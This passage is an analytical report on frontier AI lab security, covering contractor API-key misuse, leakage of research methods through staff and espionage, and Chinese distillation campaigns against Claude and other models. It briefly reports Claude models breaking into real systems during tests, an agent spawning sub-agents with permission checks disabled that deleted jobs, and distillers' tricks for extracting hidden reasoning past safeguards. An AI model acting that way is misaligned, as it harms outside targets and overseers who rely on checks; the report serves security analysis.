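| Spring 2026 | Contractors used an API key they were not supposed to have | Use of Mythos Preview and other models, but no weights or customer data | An outside tip in April |
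| Disclosed 30 July 2026 | Claude models broke into real systems during tests | Nothing from Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it |
| 25–28 July 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real targets in a test | Nothing from the laboratories | AISI reported it |

The most serious intrusion was by contractors who worked for companies that label training data for Anthropic. A few of them exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks Mythos Preview was among the models they could reach, with no filters against biological weapons. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. It could do so because the model had stayed on its own servers, and it could not have cut off the contractors' use of the model if they had taken the weights.

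techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of what may be the same incident. In that version, a group guessed where Mythos was online, using information from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data, and access that one member had as a contractor. The two accounts differ on the method. In both, people who were not Anthropic employees reached a restricted model without any sophisticated technique.

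The earlier leak was even simpler. According to vibecodehq's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*, Anthropic had left draft material about the unreleased model on an ordinary web system that anyone could reach, and removed access after Fortune contacted the company. A rival would have learned from the material that a new model existed, but not how to build one.

In the last two cases, AI models attacked other organisations and nobody stole anything from the laboratories, but the cases are relevant because they involve failures of isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models reached the internet in the three July incidents because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. In AISI's test, the access was deliberate. SL5 depends on an isolated network, and a simple mistake can connect one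 to the internet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the incidents in the table include none either. The press accounts of the security ratings in December 2026 describe weaknesses but mention no completed theft.

### What a clean record is worth

The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Let p be the chance that a state has stolen a leading model, as judged before looking at the public record, and let q be the chance that such a theft would have become public. If nothing has become public, the chance of a theft falls to

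p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen from a laboratory. If laboratories detect half of such thefts and publicly admit half of those they detect, 25% of thefts become public, and the absence of any publicly known theft lowers the chance to about 16%. If 90% of thefts became public, it would lower the chance to about 2%. Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

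Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so its owner does not find it missing. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started several others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, rud.is reports. It believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, there might have been no sign of it.

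Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting turned off both Anthropic's filters against biological weapons and the logging of anything they would have caught, on platforms where outside workers rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also thinks that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the companies employing these workers before April 2026. A foreign intelligence agency could have placed someone there in the same way, gaining access to the models and perhaps some idea of how Anthropic trains them, but not the weights.

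A company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep quiet, since announcing it could frighten customers and investors. Even a company that discloses incidents may not know whether its account is complete. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three break-ins by its models. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked whether the company could now affirm there had been no others, and complained that it had not fully answered the question before.

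The steady gap between American and Chinese models is some evidence against a large theft, since a company that had built its public models on stolen weights would probably have caught up noticeably at some point. But the gap is no evidence against a state having stolen a model and used it in secret, for example to find software flaws. It is also only weak evidence against theft in the past few months, when the leading models became much better at hacking and so more useful to an intelligence agency.

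### Discoveries that threaten encryption

The laboratories now hold other secrets that a state would want. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement, the NSA and other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Mehta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, a claim that goes further than the NSA's published wording.

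Foreign states are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, according to the NSA. New encryption protects only messages sent after people adopt it, so a way to break the old kind would stay valuable as long as the old messages matter. If that method needed few chips, most countries could also use it, unlike a stolen model.

A state that had given moderate priority to stealing a commercial model might give top priority to stealing a method for reading other governments' encrypted messages. The laboratories would then face the kind of operation that only SL5 should stop, and sooner than they would have expected from the value of their models alone. Limits on outgoing data would do little to protect the method, because it might take up only a megabyte and even SL5 allows 50 gigabytes to leave each month. A spy who got in to steal it could also read the laboratory's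 notes on how it trains its models.

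## How research methods leak through people

Limits on outgoing data can stop a large file stored in a few known places from getting out, but a person can leave with a research method in their head.

In July 2026, RAND extended its work on protecting model weights to research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected ratings from 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and interviewed eight people at length. They identified 44 routes by which an outsider could obtain a method and described five levels of protection, one for each of RAND's grades of attacker.

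### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

How easily a method leaks depends on how long it takes to describe, how many people need it for their work, where it is written down, and whether outsiders can detect it. A new way of phrasing instructions to a model takes a few sentences to explain, while a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

Even the most valuable methods can take few words to explain. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, as participants in the workshop noted.

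Of the 44 routes, 38 come from RAND's list for weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets. The first five require only that somebody hears, sees or remembers something. The experts thought several routes were feasible even for amateurs, including former employees, exposed passwords and tricking staff, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

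The experts rated spying through people as the most serious threat. Three of the 20 specialised in that kind of attack and only one in AI research, so their ratings are probably more reliable on how spies work than on which methods are worth stealing.

A thief can run a stolen model at once, but a stolen method is useful only after someone trains a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A good method, however, remains useful for later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned it before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

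### Five levels of protection

Insight security levels (ISLs), which cover research methods, build on the security levels for weights. A company first has to protect its weights to a suitable standard and then add the measures below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical additions | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions, private test versions of models | Minimal |
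| ISL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Sensitive research stays within the teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most routine state operations | Isolated networks, limits on foreign travel, staff must report relationships | Likely to reshape the organisation |
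| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Severe |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think laboratories could start on the measures up to ISL3 today. Defence contractors and other regulated companies already work under similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5, like SL5 for weights, could require government help and years of preparation.

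Compartments, which give each researcher access to only part of the work, matter most at every level from ISL2 up. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This rule is hard for AI researchers to work under, since progress often comes from combining ideas about data, model design and training. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures would protect secrets but be expensive, and they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense.

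Companies acting alone can probably reach, at most, the security level designed to stop criminals and insiders. A plan that needs to keep methods from a determined state in the next year or two cannot rely on that level.

### Job moves between laboratories

Researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, roughly 11% to 20% of staff leave each year. In June 2025, Meta named 11 researchers it had hired for a new superintelligence laboratory, most of them from OpenAI.

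Suppose 50 people know a method in detail, 18% of them leave each year, and a third of the leavers join a competitor. Three people a year would then take the method to a rival. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements, so companies have to rely on trade-secret law.

Trade secret law doesn't cover much of the knowledge that employees carry between companies. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot, Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She let xAI try again, then dismissed the new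 version for good in June. She held that asking a recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

The June ruling centered on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown that he disclosed any of its secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI had induced him to take any, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. She did not decide whether Li took anything. xAI sued him separately, and the FBI opened a criminal inquiry. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, pointed out that prosecutors could use his answers in the civil case, while his silence could count against him.

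The staff moves matter more than the legal outcome when estimating an AI lead. Eight people who knew something about how xAI builds its models joined a competitor at about the same time, and they could lawfully use their general skills there.

Job moves erode a company's lead over its American competitors much faster than they erode America's lead over China. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. At that rate, about 2% leave each year. If 20 of the 50 people who know a method were such researchers, about one would leave the country every two years, and not necessarily for China. These averages could understate the risk, because recruiters can target the person who knows most.

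### Recruitment from abroad

Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China has both tempted and coerced AI researchers to move there. The Thousand Talents Program offered them money and positions, while Operation Fox Hunt was a campaign to coerce people abroad into returning.

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 of them. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

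Ding had meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan said it had experience with Google's system and only needed "to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern had used Ding's badge several times to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China. Late in 2023 Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports.

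In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended this between May 2022 and April 2023, the period in question. Ding applied to the talent programme months later. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. That was nearly twice the six-month top of the standard range, though each trade-secret count carries a maximum of ten years. Both sides are appealing.

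The US State Department imposed sanctions in October on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

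The case is good evidence that one employee can copy a large volume of secrets for a year, even at a company with long experience of protecting data. It is much less useful for judging how much such a theft helps a rival. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models, but no public evidence shows that Ding's files brought any Chinese company closer to Google. The court also did not find that a Chinese agency had recruited him. A talent programme can attract people who already want to start a company, without a spy approaching them.

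### Conversation and publication

A researcher who explains a method over dinner leaves no record, unlike Ding, who copied files, so the evidence about leaks through conversation is mostly expert judgement. Spies use a technique called elicitation, steering a friendly conversation so that the other person gives away secrets without noticing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed to it because they value open discussion, meet at the same conferences and may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Aschenbrenner complained in *Situational Awareness* that people in San Francisco were already gossiping about such secrets at parties.

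Hearing what failed can also save a rival time. If a laboratory spent three months and a large share of its chips on an approach that did not work, one sentence about it can keep the rival from repeating the attempt. Companies rarely document such results as secrets.

Research methods used to spread most widely through publication. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading American laboratories now publish much less about how they train their models, but outsiders can still infer parts of a model's design from its answers, speed and benchmark scores. After OpenAI released o1, competitors knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, even though OpenAI had not explained how to do it. The leader also benefits when its rivals publish. For example, American researchers could read DeepSeek's paper describing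 how it trained R1.

### Recruited, coerced and planted insiders

States also recruit people who already have access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow for money. In 2023, US authorities arrested Navy sailors for passing information to China in exchange for bribes.

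Coercion often starts when a spy persuades an employee to break a minor rule. The spy then reveals that it was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless the employee goes on helping. Other spies threaten the employee's relatives. A patient state can also train its own agents until they are strong candidates for jobs at the laboratories. That is expensive, but interviews and background checks may not catch someone who has prepared for years. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted researcher would learn the secrets of only one. None of these espionage cases took place in an AI laboratory, and the public record doesn't show how often states try these methods there.

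AI assistants can bypass compartments without anyone intending it. If a coding assistant can search all of a company's code, its suggestions may show a researcher work they have no permission to see. In 2025, outside researchers found a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects. ISL4 therefore bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.

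### How leaks wear down a lead

Leaked methods reduce a lead more slowly than stolen weights, because the rival must train a model with each method before gaining anything from it. An analyst can calculate the effect by assuming that the rival learns everything the leader learns, but later.

Let c be the rival's computing power as a share of the leader's, and let d be the delay, in years, before the rival learns each method. Let k be the yearly growth rate of computing power and a that of efficiency from better methods, both as natural logarithms. The leader's effective computing power is its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The rival trails by a factor of 1/c in chips and by d years of progress in methods. Dividing the combined gap by the rate at which both sides advance gives

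lag in years = (ln(1/c) + a × d) ÷ (k + a).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so its growth rate, k, is ln 5, or about 1.61. Better methods add a threefold gain each year, so their growth rate, a, is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the rival has a fifth of the leader's chips and learns each method a year late, it trails by 12 months. If it learns each method after three months, it trails by 8.3 months, and if it learns them at once, by 7.1 months. Even if every method leaked immediately, the leader would keep more than half of its lead, as long as it kept its advantage in chips.

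These figures are illustrative. The formula assumes that every method leaks after the same delay, although some leak at once and others never do. It also assumes that a method works as well for the rival as for the leader, but some methods depend on particular chips or help only at a large scale. The study behind RAND's threefold figure estimated that efficiency takes 5 to 14 months to double, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

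| Yearly gain from better methods | Lag if methods leak at once | Lag if they leak after 3 months | Lag if they leak after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 8.8 months | 9.6 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 7.1 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 5.3-fold | 5.9 months | 7.4 months | 12 months |

The last column is the same throughout because a fivefold shortage of chips happens to equal one year's growth in computing power. Across the range, losing a year's worth of secrecy shortens the lead by about three to six months.

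The measured gap between American and Chinese models is about six months, or perhaps eight, which is close to what the formula gives for a rival that learns every method immediately. If Chinese companies have less than a fifth of the leaders' chips, the formula predicts a longer lag than the measured one. This could be because methods already reach them quickly through papers, leaks and their own research. Distillation could also explain the difference, and the real gap may be larger than the measured one because the leaders have unreleased models. If methods already spread that fast, further leaks can't shrink the present lead much more.

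Leaks could still prevent the lead from growing. In Anthropic's better scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the United States has about 11 times as much computing power as China. At the growth rates used here, that advantage in computing power is worth 10.6 months, less than the earlier estimate of 12 to 17 months because computing power has grown faster than spending. To lead by 12 months, American laboratories would have to keep each method from Chinese companies for more than three months, and to lead by 24 months, they would have to keep each one for 33 months. That secrecy would need something like ISL4 or ISL5 at every leading laboratory, since a Chinese company could learn a method widely known among them from whichever one protected it worst.

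### What Soviet atomic spies achieved

The atomic bomb is the most closely studied case of a state learning a rival's methods through people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked there, passed on more. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

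In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviets could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952. Soviet physicists tested their own design in September 1951, two years after their copy of the American bomb. It was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful. They might have finished it sooner if they had not built the copy first, so two years is a generous estimate of the time the stolen design saved.

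The American lead was four years. By these estimates, it would have been between five and a half and seven without the spies, so espionage cut it by between a quarter and two-fifths. The formula gives a similar loss, 30%, when the rival's delay in learning methods falls from 12 months to three. The match is partly luck, but in both cases a rival that knows the methods still has to build the equipment, which in AI means chips. The Soviet Union began with very little uranium and had to find it, mine it and build reactors before it had any plutonium, and spies could not shorten that work by much.

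AI differs from the bomb in other ways. Building a bomb was a fixed goal that a country had to reach only once. AI keeps advancing, so a rival needs a continuous supply of new methods and loses more when a spy leaves. The bomb's designers also worked for a single government project that vetted its staff and read their mail, while AI researchers are spread across competing companies that recruit from one another. That makes AI methods easier to steal. But China gains less from stealing them, because its large AI research community finds many methods on its own and published papers contain much of the rest.

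Soviet physicists also had to check stolen data slowly because it might have been false, but an AI company can test many methods on a small model in days.

When a laboratory suddenly stops publishing on one subject, its secrecy can show rivals that the subject is worth investigating. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

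### Skill that documents leave out

Some knowledge is hard to write down. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and harder to keep running, because that takes decades of experience. Training a large model also depends on this kind of knowledge. Runs fail for obscure reasons, and engineers learn to recognise the signs.

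This objection is strongest for thefts like Ding's. It is weaker for job moves, because the engineer brings the skill along, and for rivals such as DeepSeek that already have skilled engineers. Lohn also expects AI to weaken it. Companies are recording their processes and meetings so that AI agents can use them, which turns knowledge that used to be in people's heads into text that a hacker can copy. An AI laboratory is likely to do this earlier and more thoroughly than most companies.

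### Rivals who find the same ideas

A rival may also discover a method independently. The formula can account for this because the delay d is the time until the rival learns a method by the quickest route. Secrecy therefore stops helping once the rival would have discovered the method anyway. If rivals would have found a method within three months, perfect secrecy adds only about 1.2 months to the lead.

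DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public, but nobody has shown that it stole the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but nobody has measured how common each kind is.

OpenAI's release of o1 gave DeepSeek a useful hint by showing that the model worked. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally, competitors would have had less reason to try the same approach. Withholding a model may therefore protect its methods better than guarding the documents that describe them. But the company loses revenue, and staff who have used the model can still take what they know to a competitor.

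### What vetting would cost

Strict vetting would affect foreign researchers most, and American AI depends on them. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. ISL5's government-style vetting could exclude many of the Chinese researchers or make them leave. Lohn told the commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had already helped China recruit. He wants the United States to admit more foreign students and make it easier for them to stay, because it has a good record of keeping them.

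Strict vetting can drive researchers to go home with their skill and secrets, causing the loss it was meant to prevent. Suppose stricter rules delay each leak by a further six months but drive away enough people to slow the leader's progress on methods by 10%. If the rival's progress didn't slow, the leader would be worse off after five years, or after two if losing staff slowed the leader by 25%. Stricter rules might therefore suit a plan that needs its lead next year, but they would hurt a plan to stay ahead indefinitely unless the laboratories could replace the people they lost.

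Vetting also misses some people who leak secrets. British officials cleared Fuchs several times, although he had been a communist in Germany. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010 and was a permanent resident, a status he shared with many colleagues who stole nothing.

Rules that apply to everyone avoid much of this harm. ISL3 includes monitoring behaviour, blocking uploads of sensitive files and banning personal devices for research, whatever an employee's nationality. Those measures should have a good chance of catching someone who sends confidential files to a personal account for a year. They would do little about a researcher who remembers a method and mentions it to a friend. A laboratory can reduce that risk mainly by limiting how many people know each secret. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough.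 If he is right, a laboratory could reserve intensive vetting for those few, though they would probably include some of the people it most needs to keep.

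## Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing a file or recruiting anyone, by training its own model on that model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is legal, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict how customers may use answers to build competing models.

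### What the copier gets

A distiller gets only examples of good work, whereas a thief with the weights has the whole model, and a rival that learns a research method can use it in every model it trains afterwards. To learn from the examples, the distiller also needs a decent model of its own and chips for training. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that costs less to run. The article is a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

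Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distilled models can become better at hacking and biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

Protecting the weights does not stop someone from copying a model through its answers, because the laboratory sells those answers. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and the copier's model improves measurably at coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript is 10,000 word fragments long, or about 40 kilobytes, the whole collection is 400 megabytes. That is less than a hundredth of the data that could leave in a month even under SL5.

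### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

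MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which the agencies took as a sign that the company had prepared in advance. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, so those answers could have affected only the last stage of K3's training.

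The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models and list GPT-5 among the models it targeted. But GPT-5 came out months after the first version of R1, so its answers could have helped only later versions. The agencies make a stronger case that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of the data. However, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies did not work out the true cost.

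The agencies think the Chinese government is "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they present no direct evidence that it ordered them. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

### What Anthropic counted

Two days later, Anthropic published its own accusations against seven Chinese companies. It named Xiaomi, SenseTime and five of the six companies the agencies had named, leaving out StepFun. It gave totals for five of the seven.

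| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has checked them. The daily averages, which are calculated from them, make DeepSeek's campaign look much closer to Alibaba's than the totals do. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, so an exchange is not the same as a training example.

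Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through intermediaries. Proxy services, known as transfer stations, open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or API keys, then resell the access. Some also record their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime bought such transcripts, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a laboratory can ban an account for suspicious questions, but has much more difficulty stopping a rival from buying conversations that ordinary users have already had.

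Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a cheaper source of realistic questions by secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. They allegedly returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them and kept the results for training. One DeepSeek customer was working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the Ministry of Defence, and the relayed requests gave Anthropic, an American company, live passwords for a Russian government database.

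The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, when Anthropic first accused it, or to Reuters in November. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), presented the September claims as allegations and quoted no reply from the companies. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

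In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who sees the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from Chinese competitors. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too. Tian is right that distillation is common, but that is no defence against the charge of using fake accounts and stolen cards.

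### Hiding the reasoning

Blocking requests is a poor defence on its own. To keep Alibaba below 10,000 transcripts, Anthropic would have had to block all but about one in 15,000 of Alibaba's exchanges. So Anthropic also tries to make each transcript less useful.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the most useful part to copy, because a student model can learn from it how to work through a problem, while an answer shows only the result. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary instead of the full reasoning. When Claude uses outside tools, for example to search files or run code, it also writes short notes, similar to reasoning, between steps. As a second defence, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, replaces any note of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

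Anthropic tested the two defences by training base models, which have had only their initial training, on transcripts from its live service. With the defences on, the trained models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. This is a reasonable test of how much ordinary transcripts reveal, but it does not cover copiers who try to get round the defences. Anthropic says the defences are "not yet highly robust" against such attempts. According to rud.is, the defences applied only to Fable 5 at the end of the period covered by Anthropic's August report. Most of the campaigns Anthropic describes targeted its Opus models.

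The copiers found ways around the summaries. Along with each summary, Claude returns a code that lets Anthropic's servers find the full reasoning if the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the code, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning inside the visible answer. Another company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, then used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where a flaw let researchers move reasoning between models.

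Anthropic has since added a protection to Fable 5.1 that stops new accounts from changing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common way of getting Claude to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group.

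The three agencies recommend that companies give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, with shallower reasoning or a different style, and not tell them. A distiller that knew would switch accounts. But a company could easily mistake a large, honest customer for a distiller, and customers who know about the practice may start to doubt their results.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for developing competing AI systems, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2026). After researchers protested, Anthropic made the limits visible, and flagged requests now go to the weaker Opus 4.8, WinBuzzer (2026) reports. Suspected distillation requests also go to Opus 4.8. Rerouting them may not help much against a company that is well behind, since Z.ai ran one of its distillation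 campaigns on Opus 4.8.

Still, strong safeguards can stop a company from copying a model. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's best model, which it judged easier to copy. A laboratory's safeguards therefore protect its own model, but rivals can still reduce a national lead by copying the least protected model near the frontier.

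Legal penalties could deter copying that technical defences fail to stop. In July the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions and export restrictions over covert distillation. Just Security recommends escalating such penalties in stages because it considers the companies' technical defences insufficient. China has threatened countermeasures. Penalties could be a stronger deterrent for companies that sell abroad than for those that sell mainly in China.

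### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

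The official's claim also assumes that the gap has narrowed. On Epoch AI's index it has hardly changed since 2023, although the campaigns in the advisory began in late 2024. A better question is how Chinese companies have kept pace with far fewer chips. The formula for leaked methods can give a rough answer. If distillation cuts the computing power a company needs by a factor of m, the company gains

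months gained = 12 × ln(m) ÷ (k + a),

where k and a are, as before, the growth rates of computing power and of efficiency from better methods, which add up to about 2.71. A twofold saving is worth about three months, a threefold saving five and a tenfold saving ten. Epoch AI's tentative view was that distillation saves several-fold, but less than tenfold. If that means at least threefold, stopping it completely might widen a six-month lead to somewhere between 11 and 16 months. That is probably too high, because distillation saves little on the experiments that take up most of a laboratory's chips, and the companies would look for other ways to catch up.

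The experience of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, suggests that distilling rivals' models speeds up progress. Its founder reportedly barred his researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted that they would progress more slowly (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Chinese research papers show that even a small amount of data can be useful. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

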